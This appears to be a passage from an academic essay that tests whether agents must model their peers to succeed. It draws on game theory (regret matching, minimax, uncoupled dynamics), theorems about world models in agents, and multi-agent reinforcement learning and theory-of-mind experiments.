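Riemer and colleagues tested several open language models on 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that played the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, but its regret, the average shortfall from the best possible score, was 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. Mixtral 8x7B did better, with a regret of 0.54, and a simple program that kept tables of past play had a regret of 0.08.

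Random play can be sensible. If both players mix the three moves evenly, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither can gain by changing policy alone. An even mix also limits the damage any opponent can do. But against someone who has played rock 60 times in a row, it gives up easy wins. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a system can have the information needed to predict a peer and still fail to use it.

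A player can also have no regret without predicting anything. One who always plays paper has no regret against an opponent who always plays rock, but only by luck. Against three opponents who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, this player earns 1, 0 and −1 per round. The best response to each earns 1, so the player's average regret is 1 per round. To do well against all three, a player has to act differently with each, so its choices have to depend on something it has noticed about the opponent. According to Riemer and colleagues, agents often learn an explicit model of their peers' policies for this purpose, but the best policy does not strictly require one.

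### The good regulator theorem

A defender of premise 2 might try to prove that any agent that does well must contain a model, whether or not anyone can identify it. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. People still cite the theorem as settled. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, presents it as an established result about control and describes the thermostat as a regulator that contains a model of the room's temperature.

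Conant and Ashby's theorem supports much less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call that policy a model because it links states to actions, but it could link every state to the same action. For example, if the best way to keep a greenhouse warm were to leave the heater on, a switch jammed on would count as a model of the greenhouse.

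Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Their replacement starts with a *good set*, such as all the situations in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if at least one collection of joint states of agent and environment lies wholly inside the good set and the pair never leaves that collection once in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as its sensors respond.

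This theorem applies very widely, but the model depends on the observer, who chooses the good set and attributes the beliefs, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. Another observer could attribute different beliefs. The model may also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple artificial creatures that manage their tasks with no apparent model. For example, a walker who always keeps right might count as having a "belief" about oncoming walkers that never changes, whatever they do. If premise 2 requires only a trivial model, it is true of almost anything that manages its task, and it gives no reason to expect an agent to learn about its peers.

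### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, an accurate model of its environment can be recovered from its choices alone.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

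To see how the proof works, suppose a delivery robot has to press a button to open a sticky door, and the door opens 7 times in 10. We want to know whether the robot's policy contains this number. We have the robot press the button ten times, returning to it after each try. With its first action, the robot must commit to one of two goals: that the door opens at most *r* times, or that it opens more than *r* times.

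When *r* is 6, "at most 6" has a 35% chance and "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a robot that plans well bets on "more than 6". When *r* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, and it switches to "at most 7". The switch at 7 shows that the door opens about 7 times in 10. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome lets one reconstruct the whole table of probabilities without looking inside the robot. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

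The theorem limits the blur. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can also compensate for lower competence. If a robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001, its behaviour still reveals the probability to within 0.07. But for rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability, and the agent may not have learned them at all.

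Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

At depth 1 the bound involves division by zero, so it is useless. A second theorem shows that a better proof would not fix this. When a goal must be reached with the next action, even a perfect agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Ada is in a similar position when she chooses for a single morning. She only needs to know whether *q* is above 3/4, so she would make the same choice if it were 0.8 or 0.95.

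The theorem is about information in the policy, and it leaves open whether the agent uses that information to plan or knows it in any richer sense. The goals that Richens and colleagues study are navigation tasks for a single agent. They therefore conclude that the pressure to achieve such goals could by itself produce world models, and with them abilities that some theories trace to social complexity. The proof cannot establish that these abilities arose this way in any animal.

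### Randomness and hidden states

Two of the assumptions fit poorly with settings that contain other agents, because agents often do best to randomise their actions and cannot observe one another's thoughts. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments.

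If the agent randomises, we look for the point where it becomes more likely to choose one bet than the other. This extension needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or bet wins half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, yet we learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than in the original theorem, since choices between two sequences are enough.

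The result for hidden states is odder. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can achieve one without noticing. For the bets in the proof, the agent needs its knowledge only for the first choice. After that, it can wander at random until it reaches the right place, since there is no penalty for being slow. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

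A peer's beliefs are hidden states. An agent that cares about what its peers visibly do, and not about what they think, may need to model only their behaviour.

### Fixed peers and learning peers

Neither theorem is about peers, but one can infer something about them. Replace the sticky door with a porter who opens it for the robot 7 times in 10. If his habits are fixed, the robot's situation is mathematically the same as before. Zhu and colleagues give the general rule for folding peers with fixed policies into the environment. The probability of reaching state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* becomes

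Σ π(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over the peer's actions *b*

where π(*b* | *s*) is the probability that the peer does *b*, and *T* is the probability of reaching *s′* given what both of them do. The result is an ordinary problem for one agent. If it also meets the other assumptions, the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies, and a robot that handles many long-range goals must have absorbed the porter's effect on the door.

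This supports premise 2, but only a weak version of it. The robot needs information about what happens when it asks the porter to open the door, but it need not attribute any thoughts to him. It may not even distinguish the porter's behaviour from the door's. If the porter tries only 7 times in 10 and the door never sticks, or if he always tries and the door sticks 3 times in 10, the door opens 7 times in 10 either way. The robot can't tell these cases apart unless it can also see what the porter does. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that has only one errand or looks only one step ahead.

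Suppose instead that the porter learns. He starts by opening the door 9 times in 10, but opens it less often each time the robot blocks his way. The robot no longer has a single probability to estimate, and it can't assume that its environment is stable. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty of learning among other learners. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others are doing, so it keeps changing as they all adapt. Most of what researchers know about single learners no longer applies in this setting.

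Counting the porter's memory as part of the state of the world could restore stability, because his mood would then change according to fixed rules even though the door does not open at a fixed rate. But his memory is hidden, and the robot's goal is an open door, which it can observe, so Cifuentes's extension may not require the robot to know anything about his mood. The proof also assumes that the robot can return to the same situation repeatedly, which it cannot do if the porter never forgets an insult.

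## Succeeding among others without modelling them

A porter who learns and holds grudges is hard to model. According to premise 2, the robot must model him anyway to reach its goals. One way to test that premise is to look for policies that do well among peers without predicting them.

### A policy that is safe against anyone

In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability wins, ties and loses equally often whatever her opponent does, so she averages 0 per round. Announcing this policy beforehand would not lower her average. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses the game to introduce the *minimax theorem*. Under this theorem, every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game) has a value v. One player has a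 mix of moves that guarantees her at least v on average, and the other has a mix that guarantees at least −v.

She can find the mix from the payoff table alone. For each possible mix, she works out her average payoff against each of the opponent's moves and notes the lowest. Then she picks the mix whose lowest average is highest. She doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do, because she has accounted for all his possible moves.

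Now suppose he shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The even mixer still averages 0. A player who has noticed his habit can always play paper, which earns her 0.25 a round, but if he anticipates this, he can play scissors every time and she loses 1 a round. She can compromise by playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. This earns her only 0.0625 a round from his habit, but limits her average loss to 0.25 a round against any opponent. Modelling him lets her earn more than even mixing does, but acting on the model means she can lose to an opponent who models her.

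So whether premise 2 holds in this game depends on what "doing well" means. A player needs no model of her opponent to avoid losing on average, but to win as much as she can, she has to notice what her opponent does.

Guarantees are also worth less when the players' interests overlap. In the stag hunt, Ada's safe choice is hare, which earns her 3 whatever Ben does, although they could earn 4 each by hunting stag together. In the corridor, a walker's best guarantee comes from tossing a coin, which gets them past only half the time.

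### Learning from regret

An agent can also improve by looking back at its results. In 2000, the game theorists Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule for this, *regret matching*. After each round, the player takes the move she has just made and considers every alternative. How much more would she have earned so far if she had made the alternative every time she made this move? If she would have earned more, she may switch to it in the next round, with probability

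*R* / μ

where *R* is the gain she missed, averaged over all rounds so far, and μ is a constant large enough that she always has some chance of repeating her move.

Suppose a player has just shown rock in round 20, for the 8th time. In those 8 rounds her opponent showed paper 5 times, rock twice and scissors once, so rock scored −4. Paper would have scored 1, a gain of 5, or 0.25 for each of the 20 rounds. Scissors would have scored 3, a gain of 7, or 0.35 a round. If μ is 5, she switches to paper with probability 5% and to scissors with probability 7%, and otherwise shows rock again.

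A player who uses regret matching needs to know her own payoffs and what everyone has done, but not what anyone else wants. Fictitious play uses the same kind of record to forecast what others will do, but regret matching involves no forecast.

If all players use the rule, then the frequencies with which they play each combination of moves approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. For example, a referee in the corridor could toss a coin and privately send one walker to the north wall and the other to the south. Each walker does best by obeying if the other obeys too. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent. Regret matchers have no referee, but Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the history they all see can coordinate them. In two-player zero-sum games, the rule also earns each player the value of the game.

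This result is about long-run frequencies. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) shows that over shorter stretches, regret matchers can behave erratically and spend long periods away from equilibrium.

A player can also have no regret and still do badly. If Ada and Ben both hunt hare every morning, Ada finds in hindsight that hunting stag would have earned her nothing, because Ben was never there. Her calculation holds his behaviour fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that he would have joined her if she had kept hunting stag. She could discover this only by considering how he responds to her.

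Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* presents a later version of the rule that doesn't need a record of other players' moves. The player knows only which actions she can take and what she has earned, and doesn't know how many other players there are. Her long-run play still approaches correlated equilibrium if the others use the rule too.

### Regret testing

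Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, went further and found a rule that brings two players close to Nash equilibrium "without knowing you have an opponent", as their subtitle puts it. They describe a man who lives alone and draws his actions from hats:

1. Each hat holds the same number of tickets, and each ticket names an action, so a hat represents a mix of actions. With three actions and twelve tickets to a hat, there are 91 different hats. Many times a day, the man draws a ticket from his current hat, does what it says and puts it back.
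2. Now and then the telephone rings. While he is on the phone, he absent-mindedly picks an action at random instead of drawing a ticket.
3. At the end of the day, he works out his average payoff when he was off the phone. He also works out the average payoff of each action he took while on it.
4. If any action on the phone beat the hat's average by more than a set tolerance, he picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance of being the one. Otherwise he keeps the old hat for the next day.

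Suppose his hat mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly and his tolerance is 0.1. Unknown to him, his payoffs depend on a woman who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. He averages about 0 from the hat and about 0.25 from playing paper while on the phone. The difference exceeds his tolerance, so he changes hats. She may also be changing hats, for her own reasons.

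When the two players are far from equilibrium, at least one of them could gain by changing hats, and on most days at least one does. Eventually, by chance, they hold a pair of hats that is close to an equilibrium. From then on, a player switches only after a day when bad luck makes the averages misleading, and the chance of such a day shrinks exponentially as the days get longer. The players therefore tend to stay near the equilibrium, although neither can tell that they have reached it.

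Foster and Young proved that players who follow this procedure in any two-player game with a finite number of actions will very probably be close to equilibrium at any late enough time, if they set their tolerances, hats and days suitably for the game. If the players gradually tighten these settings, the same procedure works for every such game. Even then, a player of rock, paper, scissors has to remember only nine numbers. Germano and Lugosi extended the approach to games with more players. The procedure is extremely slow, though. The bounds in Foster and Young's proof require "days" of more than a billion billion rounds to guarantee play within 0.1 of equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors.

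The man does not know the rules of the game, and he would keep the same three telephone averages if his payoffs came from three slot machines. A defender of premise 2 could still say that these averages are a model of the woman, because anyone who knew the rules could work out from them how often she showed each move that day. But if they count as a model of a peer, premise 2 adds nothing to the obvious point that an agent has to notice which actions have good results.

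### What players miss by ignoring others' goals

Regret matching and regret testing are both *uncoupled*, meaning that how a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules that adjust each player's mix smoothly, using only the current mixes and the player's own payoffs. They proved that no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

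One of their examples has three players who each choose red or blue. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. With two colours they cannot all succeed, and in the only equilibrium each chooses by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose the second and third players mix evenly, but the first leans slightly towards red. In a slightly different game, where the third player gains a little more from one colour than from the other, this exact lean is the first player's part of the equilibrium, so she should keep it. Her own payoffs are the same in both games and she cannot see the third player's, so she has to behave the same way in both and keep the lean in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to the other players, so nobody's rule pulls their own mix back towards even. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink therefore add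 up to zero. Apart from a borderline case that the proof excludes, some disturbance must then grow and carry the players away from equilibrium.

This gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. The players lack information about what others want, but regret testers lack it too, and they get round the problem by jumping between hats at random instead of adjusting smoothly. Memory also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can settle on an equilibrium without randomised moves, if the game has one. Missing an equilibrium is not always a loss either, since Ada and Ben would be better off out of the Nash equilibrium in which they both hunt hare.

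### Forecasting one's own payoffs

Some smooth rules avoid the 2003 result by keeping track of more than the current mix. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies these *higher-order* rules. One of them extrapolates the player's own payoffs. In its simplest form, the player responds to each action's latest payoff plus the latest change in that payoff. If paper's average payoff has just risen from 0.10 to 0.15, she acts as though it were 0.20. Earlier researchers had used a rule of this kind to reach the equilibrium of the three-player colour game.

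Toonsi and Shamma studied equilibria that have no other equilibrium close by and in which every player gives every action some chance. They proved that for any such equilibrium in a game built from pairwise interactions, some higher-order rule leads to it from nearby starting points. But each rule of the type they studied fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extended the positive result to finite games in general, under a mild condition. It also presented pairs of games for which no higher-order rule can learn both equilibria.

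Reaching some equilibria also requires an internally unstable rule, which may fail to settle on the best response even when payoffs stay constant. The corridor has one such equilibrium, in which both walkers toss coins. They lose nothing by missing it, since it gets them past each other only half the time.

The extrapolation is better called a forecast of the player's own payoffs than a model of the other players. It does anticipate them in a way, since payoffs in these games change only because the players change what they do. But a player who expects paper to earn 0.20 would expect the same if the weather were making the payoff drift. Ada's count of Ben's mornings is different, because she can still use it when hares become scarce and her payoffs change. A trend in her past payoffs wouldn't help her then, because it doesn't tell her what Ben will do. If extrapolation counted as modelling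 other players, any agent that noticed a trend in a world it shared with others would count as modelling them.

### Independent learners

These theorems are about small games that players repeat many times. In larger settings, researchers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn more reward. An *independent learner* learns this way while treating all other agents as part of its environment. It has no component for modelling them, and its environment keeps changing as they learn.

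In 2020, many researchers expected independent learning to work badly for teams. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a benchmark in which a team of units from the video game StarCraft II fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. Each unit learned to estimate future reward from its own observations. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. The paper compared independent PPO with MAPPO, a variant that uses the state of the whole battle during training.

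After 10 million steps of training, independent PPO won 80% of battles on a hard map called "corridor", and MAPPO won none. On two other hard maps, independent PPO won 60% and 90% of battles, while MAPPO won 9% and 80%. Both methods won almost every battle on two easy maps. Independent PPO did poorly without clipping, and slowing the learning did not make up for this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents the disastrous updates that a changing environment can cause.

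These agents had some advantages. All the units on a team shared one set of network weights, so each unit's teammates were copies of it, and the enemy was a program that did not adapt. Win rates also do not show what a network has learned. A unit that fights beside the same kind of teammate for millions of steps may learn that teammate's habits, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect this in agents that can pursue many long-range goals. The experiment therefore shows that designers need not build in a model of peers, but it does not show whether training produces one.

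A comparison across different kinds of games gave mixed results. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained independent and multi-agent algorithms in four environments, with five runs of each:

- In a cooperative game, two agents each knew only the other's target and had to communicate it. Most independent learners scored lower than the multi-agent algorithms, but one with a memory of past observations matched them.
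- In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, a simple independent learner did well, probably because the two players could shoot aliens without coordinating. MAPPO still did better.
- In Pong, an algorithm with a built-in model of its opponent won most often, but only slightly more often than a standard independent learner. These were the only two to win more than half of their games.
- In a chase between three slow predators and one fast prey, independent learners performed well individually but did not learn to cooperate with allies or compete with enemies.

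The Pong result fits the idea that some contests require little knowledge of the opponent. A player must move the paddle to where the ball is going, and the ball's path reflects what the opponent has done. But in the chase, the best direction for each predator depends on where the others are heading.

More recent evidence suggests that giving a learner information about its teammates does not always improve its coordination. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators and two prey on small grids for 200,000 rounds. Independent learners each kept a table of values for their own five actions, while central learners kept one table per team, covering all 25 pairs of actions. Two predators counted as coordinating if they caught more as a pair than each would with a random partner, and also caught prey together or flanked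 them more often than random predators did.

Central learning made both predators and prey do worse, and predators that learned centrally coordinated no more than independent ones. One reason may be that each central learner chose its action by averaging the table over everything its partner might do. Earlier work had found that such averages come close to an independent learner's estimates. Ada's case is similar, since her count of Ben's mornings and her average catch both lead her to value stag at about 4*q*.

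When both predators instead acted on the best pair of actions in the table, they caught prey 42% faster in one condition, on the smaller grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina. This did not help on the larger grid, where in most cases they had never tried the best pair. But one predator could catch prey alone, so the task is a weak test of what happens when agents have to work together.

Independent learners do worst when an action is rewarded only if others join in. Suppose Ada and Ben both start by choosing at random. Ada's average reward is then 2 for stag and 3 for hare, so she learns to hunt hare, and Ben does the same. Each one's early random choices make the better plan look worse to the other, a problem researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO is prone to it in principle, although it did not seem to arise in their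 StarCraft battles. They suggest that a battle may break a difficult joint choice into a series of easier ones.

### Training against a copy of oneself

Programs for two-player games often learn by *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself. In zero-sum games, simple arithmetic shows why this can work. Let *v* be the value of the game to player A. Suppose A and a copy, B, play many rounds, and neither would have averaged more than ε extra per round by sticking to a single best move. Some move would have earned A at least *v* a round against B's record, so A averaged at least *v* − ε. In the same way, B averaged at least −*v* − ε. Since B's gain is A's loss, A averaged at most *v* + ε. So no move could have earned more than

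*v* + 2ε

a round against B's record. If B now mixes moves in the same proportions as in that record, no opponent can average more than this, including opponents it has never met. In rock, paper, scissors, where *v* is 0, an ε of 0.01 limits its losses to 0.02 a round.

Self-play could be said to use a model of the opponent, since the copy serves as one. The copy does embody an assumption about what the opponent wants, but in a zero-sum game that assumption follows from the agent's own payoffs, and the guarantee holds even if the real opponent wants something else. The finished policy may also contain no representation of the copy. For rock, paper, scissors, it consists of three probabilities, each close to a third, which could be calculated from the payoff table alone.

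The objection is stronger for richer games. In poker, whether a hand is good enough to call a large bet depends on which hands the opponent bets large with. A program that learned poker by self-play has adapted to the hands its copies bet large with, so it has some information about how a player like itself behaves, even if it never represents an opponent as having beliefs or plans. Something similar may have happened in the Pong experiment, where one network learned to play both sides. Lee and colleagues suspect that this helped the independent learners, and that without it they would have fallen further behind the algorithm that modelled its opponent.

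Where players have to coordinate, copies can also succeed by sharing a habit. Atif and colleagues found that on their larger grid, the default rule for breaking ties between equally good actions determined which learning method performed best. If all agents use the same rule, it can work as a convention between them. Two copies of a program could learn to keep left in the corridor and pass each other every time without modelling anyone, but then collide with an unfamiliar agent that keeps right.

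## When modelling others pays

A habit that works with one partner can fail with another, so experiments with unfamiliar partners are a good place to look for evidence for premise 2.

### Strangers with their own conventions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small guessing game. A sender sees a random number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters. A guesser sees the letter and either names a number, which scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or bails out, which scores 0. The guesser then learns the true number. Players who train together settle on a private code. In one pair's code, B means 2 and C means 3, and in another's these are swapped.

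Suppose a guesser plays 16 rounds with a new sender. If he ignores what she did in earlier rounds, each guess has a one in four chance of being right and scores −0.5 on average, so his best option is to bail out every time and score 0. If he instead keeps a table of what each letter has meant, he can bail out the first time he sees each of three letters and work out the fourth by elimination. He then scores at least 13, provided that the sender gives each number its own letter and never bails out herself. The table is a model of the sender, but like Ada's count of Ben's mornings, it doesn't involve a theory of mind.

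Ni and colleagues ran their main tests in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. They first trained a pool of ten partners, giving each random extra rewards for actions such as picking up plates so that they developed different habits. They then sorted the partners into groups that worked well together and trained a specialist for each group, instead of the usual single agent for the whole pool. During a game, their program predicts what the new partner is about to do, such as fetch an onion, and hands control to the specialist whose group best fits that partner.

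With ten new partners, this program matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, both methods improved as Ni and colleagues increased the training pool from 5 partners to 75, but the program with specialists improved more.

The single agent could also watch its partner and adapt, so the comparison is between an explicit model and whatever one network learns on its own. The explicit model did not need much psychological detail. The standard version distinguished 44 intentions, but a version that predicted only the six basic game actions scored just slightly lower on average. The new partners were trained the same way as the old ones, so they were only somewhat unfamiliar.

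In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller experiment that resembles the corridor. Two simulated agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to swap places. They use *active inference*, which means they choose actions they expect to produce preferred observations and reduce their uncertainty. The quickest route crosses the central square, but if both agents arrive there together, they get stuck permanently.

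When each agent treated the other's moves as random, both headed for the centre and neither reached its goal. When one agent inferred the other's goal and used it to predict the other's moves, it took a route one step longer and both arrived. In a second task, both agents knew about the same apple. Without theory of mind, both went for it and they ate one apple between them. When one agent had theory of mind, it looked elsewhere and they ate two.

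The differences are large, but they come from illustrative runs, and the agents without theory of mind had an unusually poor idea of each other. An agent that only counted how often others crossed the centre might have gone round it too.

### Situations that never repeat

A familiar partner can also become hard to predict if the situation keeps changing. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied this in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), using Colored Trails, a game for three players on a board of 25 coloured tiles. A player steps onto a tile by handing in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 50 points for reaching their goal, lose 10 for each tile they fall short, and earn 5 for each unused chip. Two bidders each offer to swap chips with a third player, the responder, who accepts whichever offer helps her more, or neither.

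A bidder without theory of mind learns only from experience which offers tend to succeed. A bidder who has it looks at the board from the responder's side, sees which chips she needs, and works out what his rival will probably offer her. De Weerd and colleagues gave the players 1,000 practice games, measured how much a bidder gained from trading in the next game, and averaged over 5,000 runs. These are the gains against a rival without theory of mind:

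| Setting | Bidder without theory of mind | Bidder with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals every time | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals every time | 0 | 22.0 |

The zero arises because a bidder initially expects every offer to succeed, so he asks for all the responder's chips and offers none. Experience doesn't correct him, because five colours and 25 tiles allow about 300 million billion boards and he has almost certainly never seen the current one. A learner that could generalise between similar boards would presumably do better, even without attributing goals to anyone, so 22 points probably overstates what theory of mind adds.

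Still, the advantage has a general cause. Knowing what a person wants often helps predict what they will do even after the situation changes, whereas a record of their past responses may not. This is why Ada's count failed when Ben heard that the herd had gone.

Bidders could end up worse off when both modelled their rival than when neither did. On the unchanging board, two bidders without theory of mind each gained 15.0 on average and the responder gained 21.4. When De Weerd and colleagues tested two bidders who could each reason about a rival who was reasoning about them, the bidders gained only 14.4 each, while the responder gained 28.1. The three players together gained more, but competition between the bidders passed the extra value to the responder. Each bidder still did better by modelling his rival than by not doing so.

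### Learning to work out who the partner is

In Colored Trails, the programmers built theory of mind into the players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network would learn through training to adapt to its partners, and what would follow if it did.

In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both earn 3 points a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. In any single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

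Each episode lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its training episodes against another learner and half against a simple fixed player chosen at random. Each fixed player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learners had to infer from the history of play whom they were facing.

Learners trained on this mix came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and two algorithms, an ordinary independent learner and one that used a network to predict how the game would continue.

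In two comparison runs, the learners ended up defecting against each other. In one, they trained only with another learner, so they never met the varied fixed players. In the other, they trained on the full mix, but Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each episode which fixed player they faced, or that they faced another learner. It is surprising that this extra information led to a worse result, and Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps:

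1. An agent that meets many different players learns to identify its partner during the first rounds and then play a best response. It does this *in context*, meaning that its behaviour adapts to the history of the episode while its network stays the same.
2. Another player can exploit an agent that adapts in this way, by making cooperation its best response to unfair treatment. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to do exactly this. The tactic is known as *extortion*.
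3. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating more. Further training strengthens the change until they cooperate.

An extorter might, for example, cooperate in 7 of 11 rounds with a partner who always cooperates, and eventually stop cooperating with one who always defects. With the payoffs above, the partner earns about 1.9 a round by cooperating and about 1 by defecting, so a partner who chooses between the two will cooperate. The extorter then earns about 3.7 a round. If the learners know from the start whom they are facing, they don't need to adapt during the episode, so neither can extort the other and the pressure that led to cooperation disappears.

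This experiment supports premise 2 in one respect, because the learners reached cooperation only when they had to infer what their partner was like. But the same ability left the frozen agent open to exploitation, which a player who always defects would have avoided. Whether adapting to others helps an agent depends partly on whether they have learned to exploit that adaptation. The experiment also tested only small networks playing one game with two moves.

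### Reasoning from beliefs that are too optimistic

If modelling others pays, it should spread in a population where successful strategies replace less successful ones. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, tested this in a simulation of the *centipede game*. Two players take turns to claim the larger share of a pot or pass, and the pot doubles each time someone passes. If Ada moves first, a four-step game can end in five ways:

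| How the game ends | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ada takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ben takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ada takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Ben takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, Ben gets 3.20 if he takes and 1.60 if he passes, so he should take. Ada can foresee this, so she should take at step 3. Ben can foresee that, so he should take at step 2, and Ada should therefore take 0.40 at step 1. People rarely play this way in experiments, where most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

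Each simulated player has a belief about when others will take and a number of levels of reasoning. Suppose Ada believes that others try to take from step 3. With no levels of reasoning, she does the same. With one level, she tries to take before them, at step 2. With two, she expects Ben to reason that way and takes at step 1. The players also make mistakes, so at each level they sometimes arrive at a step too early or too late.

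Lenaerts and colleagues let 25 combinations of belief and reasoning depth compete in a population of 500, where players tended to copy those who earned more. They set the strength of selection and the error rate (about 19%) to best match people's behaviour in earlier experiments. Most players came to reason about others, usually two levels deep. They also became optimistic, in that they started their reasoning from the belief that the game would last longer than they themselves would let it.

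The optimism probably helps because each level of reasoning tends to move a player's choice earlier. A player who first assumes that nobody will ever take, then reasons two or three levels from there, still waits long enough for the pot to grow, but one who starts from a more accurate belief may reason all the way back to step 1.

The result depends partly on whether the pot changes size and how often players make errors. When the pot stayed the same size throughout, players who took early without reasoning were the most common. Lenaerts and colleagues also pitted optimists who reason three levels deep against players who take at once without reasoning. At error rates up to 6%, the players who take at once always won, and the optimists had the advantage only above 12%.

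The results also depended on the rule players used to reason. In the main version, a player moves to an earlier step only if that gives a higher payoff. Under two other rules, the best match to human behaviour consisted mostly of players with zero or one level of reasoning, and strong selection led back to taking at once. Because Lenaerts and colleagues set the model's parameters to fit human play, its resemblance to human play is only modest evidence that theory of mind evolved this way.

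Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let different kinds of reasoner compete in the same sort of game. Some erred towards taking late, some erred towards taking early, and some took at once, as the textbook argument implies they should. Those who erred towards taking late did best, and those who took at once never took over the population.

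With the level of error that best fitted one set of human data, the population could settle into a stable mix in which about 60% reasoned one level deep with an optimistic bias, and 40% held out for the highest payoff without reasoning about others at all. Both types earn the same on average in a stable mix, since otherwise one would grow at the other's expense. So the players who did not model others did as well as the majority who did, which casts doubt on the "must" in premise 2.

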